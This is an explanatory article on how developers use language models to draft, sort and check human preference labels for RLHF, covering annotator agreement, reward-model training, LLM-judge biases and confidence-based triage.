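# Using AI models to draft and sort human feedback labels, and where this stops working

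## Human feedback data and the argument for sharing the labelling with a model

Human feedback data are people's judgments of an AI model's output, such as which of two answers is better, how good an answer is on a scale of one to five, whether it is safe, or how it should be corrected. Developers use these judgments to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and collects human judgments of its answers. The developer then trains a second model to predict those judgments, and adjusts the first model so that the second scores its answers highly.

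Developers ask people to judge answers because nobody has managed to write down what makes an answer good. A program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether a story is engaging. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds the practical reason that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### A preference pair, and what it costs

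Most of this data comes as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives an example from a labelling experiment. The prompt is a question about why people call Lucifer the morning star. One response explains, rather clumsily, that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The other states that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the brightest thing in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator (the person who labels the item) picked the explanation about Venus. The label records only that choice, so it leaves out that the chosen response was long-winded and that the other was false.

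The people who do this work vary a great deal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built the HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers from two online job platforms chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. At one stage about twenty people produced some 80% of the data. The researchers mostly let the workers use their own sense of "helpful" and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used a screened team of about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT models. They ranked between four and nine responses at a time, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairs.

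Later projects were larger and more specialised. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science items and software engineering work experience for code. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to +3 and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They were not allowed to use language models.

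As of 2026, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a model's label costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs roughly $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks, and buyers must book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Sometimes access is a bigger obstacle than money. When a company wants a model adapted to its confidential documents, its own experts may be the only people allowed to read them all.

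### From labels to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on preference pairs, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

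Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Venus answer 2.0 and the planet answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer the Venus answer 82% of the time. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the pairs. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 with the annotator's actual label and would have been 1.70 if the annotator had clicked the wrong button. A label pushes the two scores apart or together with a force equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label, which is 0.18 for the correct label and 0.82 for the mistaken one. In this example, where the reward model already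 ranks the pair correctly, a wrong label pushes about four and a half times as hard as a right one.

The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so whatever the reward model has learned from its labels carries over into the language model's behaviour. The formula assumes that each response has a single hidden strength and that every label is a noisy measurement of it, so it does not account for careful people who disagree because they want different things.

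### How often annotators agree

The plainest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two people give the same label. It flatters them, since two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the formula, $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their usual mix of labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428, which is less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The paper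 reports the same value for Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two annotators.

Kappa is misleading when one label dominates. *SpecEval* (2025) had people judge whether models' responses complied with written rules of behaviour, and kappa was low because most responses complied. If two raters each label 95% of responses compliant, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so agreeing on 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

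Raw agreement on the well-known datasets mostly falls between 60% and 77%. Annotators for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement was 72.6% among the InstructGPT contractors and 77.3% among a second group hired without the screening test. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Wu showed pairs from HH-RLHF to fifty new participants, whose choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time.

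How often annotators agree depends partly on the question they are asked. Annotators for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Agreement also depends heavily on how hard the comparison is. For the summary dataset, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement was about 95%.

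Published kappas need more care, because several were calculated after the data had been cleaned. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 once the team had removed untrusted annotators and kept only the three closest labels for each item. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 after also keeping the three closest labels and removing every pair on which those three still differed by more than two points. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which looked specifically for disagreement, found 0.389 in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in another dataset, MultiPref. (All these figures use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.) The 0.890 measures agreement only on the pairs that were kept, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how often people agree on a pair when they first see it.

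A model that matches a single annotator's label 72% of the time on the summary data does about as well as a second annotator would, so "as good as a person" is an easier standard to meet than it sounds. For a stricter test, researchers use gold labels, which are carefully made human labels against which the others are judged.

### Four things a model can do

People often use "AI feedback" for four rather different jobs.

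A model can replace the annotators. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) took all its labels from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade outputs. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The paper used a judge so that it could compare ways of selecting response pairs at scale and low cost, and it states that it does not aim to replace human judgment altogether.

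A model can also draft labels. It proposes a "pre-label" before any person has judged the item, and the developer then decides whether a reviewer will check it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels to guide the drafts. For each new pair, the system looks up similar pairs that people have already labelled, puts them into the prompt as examples, and pools the answers of several models. The team kept human labels in a "gold" set and the models' labels in a separate "silver" set.

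Triage means sorting items into those whose pre-label the developer accepts and those that a person must judge. An auto-accepted item is one whose pre-label enters the dataset without anyone seeing it. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a triage router that sends each item to either a person or a language model.

Error flagging picks out existing labels, made by people or models, that are probably wrong. One way to do this is to train a reward model on the labelled pairs and look for pairs where it scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

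A model that does one of these jobs well may still do another badly. A judge may match crowdworkers well enough on average to be a decent replacement for them, but be unsuitable for triage because its output doesn't usefully indicate which of its labels are wrong.

Lambert traces the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", or RLAIF, to Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of principles, the constitution, and used it twice. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using principles from the list, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. Then a model read pairs of answers alongside some of the principles and chose the better answer in each pair, and these choices replaced human labels in otherwise ordinary RLHF. In 2023 UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4, made model labelling popular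 among researchers who could not afford human annotators. Lambert reports that leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the mix of human and model labels behind current models is not public.

### The argument for sharing the work

The natural next step is to combine the four jobs and reserve human labelling for the items that need it. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for this. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label. The researchers keep the well-supported labels, send suspicious ones to people, retrain the reward model on the result, and repeat. On HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, they report labels as accurate as those from full human labelling, with 6–7% of the human effort. Models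 trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on the fully human-labelled sets.

At $5 a label, which is within Lambert's range, having people label 100,000 pairs would cost $500,000. If a model labels all of them for under $1,000 and people relabel 7,000 of them for $35,000, the total cost is about $36,000. The other 93,000 pairs then have only the model's label.

Stated in full, the reasoning needs five premises:

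1. On clear items, a model's label is as good as a person's. "How a model drafts labels, and on which items its drafts are good" tests this.
2. Developers can recognise the clear items without asking people, for instance from the model's confidence, a number meant to say how likely its label is to be right. "Deciding which items go to a person" takes this up, including whether such numbers match the model's real accuracy.
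3. People do better than the model on the items that remain. Three sections test this on different material: "Judgments on which people disagree", "Cultural knowledge that is not written down" and "Errors that only a specialist notices".
4. A person who checks a pre-label adds a judgment of their own, and does not just go along with the suggestion. See "What a person adds when checking a model's label".
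5. The errors that get through are few or harmless. "Finding labels that are probably wrong" asks how many of them a second pass can catch, and "Errors that only a specialist notices" looks at some that are hard to catch.

Therefore, the argument concludes, a small amount of human work yields data of human quality.

The first two premises justify auto-accepting the 93,000 pairs, and the third justifies spending the $35,000 on people. The fourth matters whenever those people see the model's answer before giving their own. The fifth depends on the kind of error as well as the number. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while a model's labels are consistent but biased. At an error rate of 3%, the 93,000 auto-accepted pairs would contain 2,790 wrong labels. If these all favoured longer answers, for example, they would push the reward model towards favouring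 length, whereas random errors would push it in many different directions.

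## How a model drafts labels, and on which items its drafts are good

According to the first premise, a model labels clear items as well as a person does. Whether that is true depends partly on how the developer gets the label, since the same model labels better or worse with a different prompt. It also depends on which items count as clear.

### From a prompt to a pre-label

To get a pre-label, a developer puts a question, two answers and a guideline into a prompt and asks a model which answer is better. In the pair about why people call Lucifer the morning star, for example, one answer is right but long-winded and the other is false. Lambert reprints an influential guideline from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots. It lists criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and requires a short explanation before the verdict. It also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the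 answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

A guideline this general doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against readability, and the choice in the Lucifer pair depends on that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* therefore had models write a note on each item before any labelling. The note gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user probably wanted, and how to decide between the answers. People who checked 500 of these notes rated the instructions for deciding at 4.03 out of 5 on average.

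Telling a model to ignore something doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told seven LLM judges to ignore the order of the two answers, in wording much like MT-Bench's, and then swapped the answers. The swap changed 37 in every 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024, beyond those that changed when the researchers resent the same prompt. This preference for an answer because of its place in the order is called position bias. It has nearly disappeared in the five judges from 2026, with at most 6 changed verdicts per 100.

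The human-labelled examples come next. The Skywork system turns each item and its note into a list of numbers that represents its content, then picks up to eight labelled pairs whose numbers are closest to those of the item being labelled. These examples show the model what this group of annotators prefers. If the annotators chose the shorter answer in several examples, that may offset any bias the model has towards long ones.

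Skywork also shuffles the two responses, so that the better one comes first about half the time. This keeps position bias from favouring one kind of answer across the dataset, but individual labels can still be wrong because of the order. A developer can catch these errors by asking the model to judge the pair in each order and treating it as undecided if the verdicts differ, though this doubles the cost.

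Even with the order fixed, a model can give different verdicts on the same pair. The 2026 judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on ordinary preference pairs when given the same prompt again. Developers deal with this by sampling several verdicts and taking the majority. If a judge picks the better response in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Repeated sampling reduces random variation, but it makes a bias worse. If the judge picks the better response in only 40% of runs, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run.

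A vote across different models is meant to counter biases that one model has and the others lack. The usual worry is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. Skywork first takes a majority within each model and then merges the results across models. How much a cross-model vote helps depends on how different the models are. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them, although some of this apparent bias may just reflect better answers.

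Models also tend to fail on the same items. When Lukassen and colleagues tested model judges on answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the item explained 90% of the variation in which verdicts flipped. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, and others almost none. If the same rewrite misleads all five judges on a panel, they will vote unanimously for the wrong verdict.

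None of these steps is designed to remove length bias, and the direction of that bias has changed since 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas the 2026 judges mark them down. When the padded answer was the better one, all five judges did this often enough to count as biased. A developer who still corrects for a preference for long answers may now be increasing the bias.

These methods cost more than asking a model once. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues list, one verdict from each of the five 2026 judges costs about 1.3 cents in total, so four runs of each would cost about 5 cents per pair. For 100,000 pairs that is about $5,300, still only about 1% of the earlier estimate for human labels. Including examples would add to this cost because they lengthen the prompt.

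### What the human labels contributed in Skywork-Reward-V2

The Skywork team started from 40 million preference pairs in public datasets, nearly all of which contained text written by models. Most of the work was deciding whether a pair's existing label was right, so the models checked labels as much as they drafted them.

Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced the gold set. The team says fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. At the pace it reports, 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, the total would be nearer 100,000. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts, and had a model run any code. They could consult chatbots as long as the final judgment was their own. For many objective pairs, a model had already marked each response as correct or incorrect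 before the annotator began.

The silver set grew over eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. The system then fetched unlabelled pairs similar to the gold pairs, with more for those on which the model did worse. It fetched eight for each gold pair the model got wrong, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, for each pair it got right with probability $p$, which means four at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.95$. The LLM judges then labelled the new pairs using human-labelled examples, as described above.

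The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage gave a pair's existing label a probability above 0.5, the pair kept that label without a new annotation. This is a very low threshold (see "Deciding which items go to a person"). LLM judges re-examined the other pairs. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also had to give the same label before it entered the final set of 26 million. When people checked a sample of the kept labels, they agreed with 86% of them.

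The team ran ablations, which compare versions of a system with and without a given part, on only the first of the eight rounds. They scored each version by the resulting reward model's average on a set of benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with LLM judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which the team says could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Adding retrieved human examples to the judges' prompts raised it by 0.9 points over plain model labelling.

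The difference grew over the rounds. After eight rounds, a separate run without human guidance scored 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the version with human labels and examples.

People were not clearly better labellers than models when they worked without help. In another ablation, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, about as little as unaided models did in the ablation above. With the model-written notes they improved it by 1.1 points, and with the notes, search engines and chatbots by 3.2. The team used a different subset of pairs for each condition, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise.

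The team also labelled its gold pairs again by different methods and counted how often each method reproduced the gold label:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

Models alone scored 6 points lower than unaided people on objective pairs and 13 points lower on subjective ones. Models with human guidance scored higher than unaided people on both.

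However, the comparison favours the methods that involve models, because the annotators who made the gold labels could consult chatbots and model-written notes. The retrieved examples also came from the same gold set, so the judges may have learned those annotators' habits as well as how to judge better.

Test sets can be circular in the same way. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, LLM judges drafted the preference labels, then people checked all of them and dropped any case on which they could not reach a consensus. The researchers acknowledge that using such labels to test other LLM judges may be circular. Their answer relies partly on the human check, which helps only to the extent that the checkers judge independently of the draft. The section "What a person adds when checking a model's label" discusses this.

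### What makes an item clear

The models Skywork used got a quarter of the objective pairs wrong, so they can't be left to label every objective item alone. It is more useful to select items by how ambiguous they are, judged from signs that are visible before anyone labels the pair. An item has low ambiguity if at least one of the following signs favours one response and none favours the other.

- **A checkable answer.** One response gives the right result and the other does not, and a program, a calculation or a reliable reference can settle which is which.
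- **A plain rule violation.** One response breaks a written rule, such as a word limit or a ban on giving out private addresses, and the other keeps it.
- **A large quality gap.** One response is so much worse that its faults are obvious without specialist knowledge, for example because it breaks off halfway or answers a different question.

There is good evidence for the first sign. When the Skywork team pooled all its LLM judges into a panel, the panel picked the correct response in 89.6% of pairs from a benchmark with verifiable answers. On a benchmark of people's votes between chatbots, it matched the vote in 75.7% of pairs. Checkable answers also let the developer test the judge. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) used GPT-4o to score responses, then checked the mathematics and programming items against known answers, which it notes is not always feasible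 for subjective tasks. The sign applies only when the responses differ in correctness, because if both are right, the choice depends on style.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) directly tests the effect of the quality gap. Six small models compared pairs of school texts and student essays that people had already rated, seeing each pair in both orders. Five of the models gave the same verdict in both orders for 84–97% of the pairs with the largest gaps in human ratings, but for only 57–78% of those with the smallest. The sixth, Gemma-3-4B, was unreliable throughout, with about 50% consistency even on the largest gaps. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, but across the models and datasets, consistency on the wide-gap pairs correlated closely with how well a model reproduced the human ranking.

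Brocai and Becker knew the size of each gap in quality because people had rated the texts. A developer with new, unlabelled pairs doesn't have those ratings, but can create the gap instead. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers paired responses with deliberately worse ones, so they knew which was better without a judge.

But pairs that are easy to label may teach a model less. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), researchers trained a small model on pairs that each set one stronger model against one weaker one. Over five such combinations, its average score on seven benchmarks rose by 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for an existing mix of preference data. This fits the way reward models learn, since a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes its scores.

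Three invented pairs illustrate the definition. In the first, a user asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. One response gives 16:15 and the other 16:05. A model can label this pair because the answer can be checked, only the first response is right, and the second has no other advantage.

In the second example, a user asks for a description of a kettle in under 50 words. One response is a little flat and has 44 words, while the other is livelier and has 130. The first is better because it meets the word limit, provided the difference in writing is modest. A judge that favors lively prose could still choose the wrong one, so the developer would do better to have a program count the words than to rely on the judge's impression.

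In the third, a user asks which is higher, 3.8 or 3.11. One response picks 3.8 and the other 3.11. As a decimal, 3.8 is larger, but 3.11 is the later version of the programming language Python. So although this looks like the easiest of the three, the answer can't be checked unless the conversation shows which the user meant. CALM, the collection of bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues used, illustrates its tests with almost the same pair and treats 3.8 as correct. Repeated sampling and a vote would help little if every judge read the numbers as decimals.

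The third pair shows that the definition depends on a person or model noticing the signs correctly. Skywork used models for this step as well. They classed 74.8% of pairs as objective, and people who checked a sample agreed with the models' classifications 87.4% of the time. At that rate, about 12,600 of every 100,000 pairs would be in the wrong group before any model had labelled them.

### Results with the judges of 2026

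Skywork used models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. The early rounds used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, and the last stage added models with web search, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The team wondered whether stronger models would still need the human guidance, but could not afford to try the newest ones at scale.

Lukassen and colleagues ran GPT-4o and five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same pairs of responses. On a set of real user questions from public preference datasets, GPT-4o agreed with the dataset's label 65% of the time, and the newer judges agreed 72–80% of the time. Even a good judge is unlikely to reach 100%, because some of the rejected responses may be as good as the chosen ones.

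In the other set, both responses answer a science or mathematics question correctly, but one is deliberately less clear and coherent. GPT-4o judged 99% of these pairs correctly, and the 2026 judges 94–98%. GPT-4o's score left hardly any room for improvement, so the gains since 2024 have come on pairs where the better response is less obvious.

The 2026 judges scored high on clear pairs, but their average accuracy fell to 77–84% when the researchers used versions with padding or an emotional tone added to one of the responses. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the altered versions and may have made some answers less clear, so part of the drop may reflect sound judgment. Even so, a developer can't assume that a large difference in substance will keep presentation from affecting a label.

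These tests do not include people, so they cannot show whether the models are as good as a person, but three smaller comparisons can. For *$R^3$* (2026), a project on training robots to reason in words, three people and three recent models graded the same 100 responses. The models matched the majority of the three people on 90, 91 and 93 items, and the individual annotators matched it on an average of 94.7. The annotators' average is slightly inflated because each of them had a vote in the majority. *$R^3$* reports that nearly all of one model's misses were on items that people also found ambiguous.

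In *Minerva* (2026), a study of models for analysing cyber threats, GPT-5.2 scored 100 answers using a rubric, a written list of what to give marks for. It agreed with the average of two annotators' scores about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

The largest comparison comes from Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*. They used 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, which human raters had marked on 103 criteria. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved the raters' agreement on 91 of the criteria. They tested 523 prompt configurations and 15 models to find that combination, and they needed the human marks to know which was best. They conclude that checking against human ratings is still necessary.

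On this evidence, the first premise is broadly right for items with a visible reason to prefer one response, if the prompt contains proper criteria and the developer has tested the judge on similar human-labelled items. It does not hold for every item that a model would class as objective. The same tone and padding mislead judges from different companies, so the remaining errors are not random.

### What developers publish about their own mix

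Several developers describe how they combine human and model labels, and at least one favours the human label when the two conflict. Cohere's report on its model *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model trained in two stages. The first used about 4 million pairs that a group of other reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality pairs labelled by people, models or both. If a model's label contradicted a human one, Cohere moved the pair back to the first stage. For pairs that counted as true ties, it set the target probability at 0.5, which teaches the reward model to score both responses equally. Cohere also collected human opinions on the style of code and explanations, partly so that the model would not simply learn an LLM judge's preferences.

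NVIDIA uses human labels to train the judge. According to its report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained an existing language model to compare responses, using human comparisons from HelpSteer3, people's votes from a public chatbot site and synthetic safety data. This judge then scores responses from the model in training. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used the same mix of data, had the judge compare every pair of responses to a prompt, and added an adjustment that favours the shorter of two equally good answers.

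For *GLM-4.5* (2025), the Chinese developer Z.ai used fixed rules, feedback from models, and a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Its report on *GLM-5* (2026) describes rules, two kinds of reward model, and responses that human experts wrote as examples of natural style. These experts set the standard by writing answers instead of choosing between two machine-written ones.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple's human graders had trouble agreeing on a preference when they also found it hard to tell how helpful the responses were. Apple trained a separate reward model to predict how coherent the labels for a prompt would be, and used it only to select prompts for training. In effect, Apple used a model to look for low-ambiguity items.

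*Rufus-Air* (2026) goes furthest, with a published recipe for training a language model without collecting any new human labels. It takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, ignores that dataset's human preferences in this stage of training, and uses one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models to score the responses. The human judgment that still enters the process comes from the fewer than 20 people who labelled Skywork's gold set. It reaches the Rufus-Air team through LLM judges and a reward model, and the team had no part in choosing or instructing those labellers.

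## Deciding which items go to a person

Once a model has drafted a label for every item, the developer has to choose which labels to accept and which items to give to people. Dividing the work this way makes sense if developers can identify the clear items without asking anyone, and if people label the other items more accurately than the model does. Average accuracy can't show whether either condition holds, because the choice depends on how the model and the annotators compare on particular items.

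### When a human label is worth its cost

Suppose that on some item the model's label is right with probability $p_m$ and a person's label with probability $p_h$. A wrong label costs the developer $L$, and asking a person costs $c$. Accepting the pre-label has an expected cost of $(1-p_m)L$, while asking a person has an expected cost of $c+(1-p_h)L$. Asking is cheaper when

$$(p_h-p_m)\,L > c$$

In words, the accuracy a person would add, multiplied by the cost of an error, has to exceed the price of asking.

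Low confidence in the model's label is a reason to ask a person only if the person would do better. If a human label costs $5, and the model is right 55% of the time on an item where a person is right 60% of the time, asking the person gains five points of accuracy. That is worth the money only if a wrong label costs more than $100. On another item, the model is right 90% of the time and a specialist 99%. Asking the specialist at the same price is worth it once a wrong label costs more than about $56, even though the model is much more reliable on this item.

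In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a simpler rule for pattern-recognition machines that can decline to answer. Applied to labelling, it amounts to assuming that people are always right ($p_h = 1$), so the developer should ask a person whenever the model's accuracy on the item is below $1 - c/L$. If a label costs $5 and an error $50, the cut-off is 90%. A single cut-off on confidence also works if people are equally accurate on every item, but it goes wrong if items that are hard for the model are also hard for people.

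By Chow's rule, the 0.5 threshold in the second stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2* was low. It is right only if an error costs about twice as much as a human label, or $0.20 to $1.40 at Skywork's prices. But the team could hardly have asked people to label tens of millions of pairs.

In practice nobody knows $L$ exactly, because the harm from a wrong label depends on what the reward model learns from it. A developer with a fixed budget can manage without an exact figure. If errors are about equally harmful and labels cost about the same, the best plan is to rank the items by how much accuracy a person would add and send them to people in that order until the money runs out.

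Researchers call the general problem "learning to defer". *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes it as training a system to decide when to pass an item to an expert instead of making its own prediction, and cites early papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Such a system can learn where the expert is strong as well as where the model is weak, but it needs expert labels to do so. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies experts with limited time, points out that the loss from accepting the model's answer is unknown in advance and can be observed only on items sent to the expert. If the system never sends a high-confidence item, it can't learn how often those labels are wrong, which is one reason to audit a sample of them (see "What human sign-off is for").

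### What a confidence number is worth

Since $p_m$ is unknown for a new item, developers use the model's confidence in its place. The model is well calibrated if the two match, so that 80% of the labels given 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of labels grouped by confidence.

Triage needs confidence scores that separate right labels from wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A judge that is right on 88% of items and reports 88% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a developer choose which items to send to a person. A judge that reports 99% on all its right labels and 97% on all its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but a cut-off of 98% would separate them perfectly. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC,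 the probability that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower score means that wrong labels tend to have higher confidence than right ones. With enough gold labels, a developer can correct poor calibration by measuring the real accuracy at each level of confidence, but this doesn't help when right and wrong labels have the same confidence.

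Developers estimate a judge's confidence in four main ways. One is to read the probability that the model assigned to the word or symbol giving its verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, and that where they do, the numbers exceed 0.999 once the judge has to answer in a fixed format. This may be because the judge has already reached a conclusion in its reasoning and the verdict only repeats it. For three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, so the judges tended to be more confident in their errors than in their correct verdicts. Using the judge's written reasoning instead, for instance whether its separate checks supported its verdict, raised the AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70.

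Averaging the probabilities over a whole answer seems to work better than using the verdict alone. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this average on questions with checkable answers and found it better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. On a set of logic puzzles, a system that divided the work between a small model and people saved 44% of the cost of human labelling when it used the average, and 1% when it used stated confidence.

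A model's stated confidence is the easiest kind to collect, but it is usually too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges' confidence considerably overstated their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

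A third approach is to ask the judge the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that this overstated accuracy for judges from the Llama family and understated it for Qwen 32B, so a cut-off chosen for one judge may not suit another. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. The judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested disagreed with the dataset's label far more often than they changed their own verdicts, so many of those disagreements would look like confident labels.

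*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares these signals on GPT-4.1 mini. On 50 graduate-level science questions, the share of agreeing samples correlated most strongly with correctness (0.31), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to keep. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. On competition mathematics, every signal was weak. The paper concludes that none of them is reliable on its own.

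The fourth source is the reward model's margin, which is the difference between its scores for the two responses. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this margin into a probability. The margin can mislead because the reward model learned from earlier labels. If those labels favoured longer answers, the margin may be large for a label that wrongly favours the longer answer.

Training can improve a model's confidence estimates, but they remain less reliable on new material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a training method called CalibSFT. With repeated samples, CalibSFT cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. Even after training, the error on unfamiliar questions was slightly larger than the error on familiar ones before training. When a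 company labels answers about its own products, the questions are likely to be unfamiliar to the model.

Discarding uncertain labels can achieve very little. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on up to 500 human-labelled pairs and used it to label about 50,000 more. When they kept only its confident labels, precision barely rose, and the dataset shrank faster than its quality improved. On two of the three datasets, the errors clustered on pairs of similar length, which the researchers consider the most subjective. A manual check of the most confident errors found no consistent pattern. The result may not apply to LLM judges, since this was a probe on small models. But it does show that a labeller can choose fairly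 well between responses without giving any useful sign of which choices are wrong.

### When several judges agree

When a developer asks more models to check a doubtful label, several approvals can be misleading, as Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) show in *JABER*. In their example, an annotator prefers the longer of two responses, and two judges that also favour length approve the label. A system that counts these approvals as independent assigns more confidence to the wrong label with each one.

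Suppose, for illustration, that a label has an 80% chance of being right, and that each checking model approves 90% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. If the checks are independent, two approvals raise the chance to 98.8%. But if half of the wrong labels come from a bias that the checkers share, and the checkers approve those labels 90% of the time, as they do right ones, two approvals raise the chance only to about 88%. Further approvals can't raise it above 89%.

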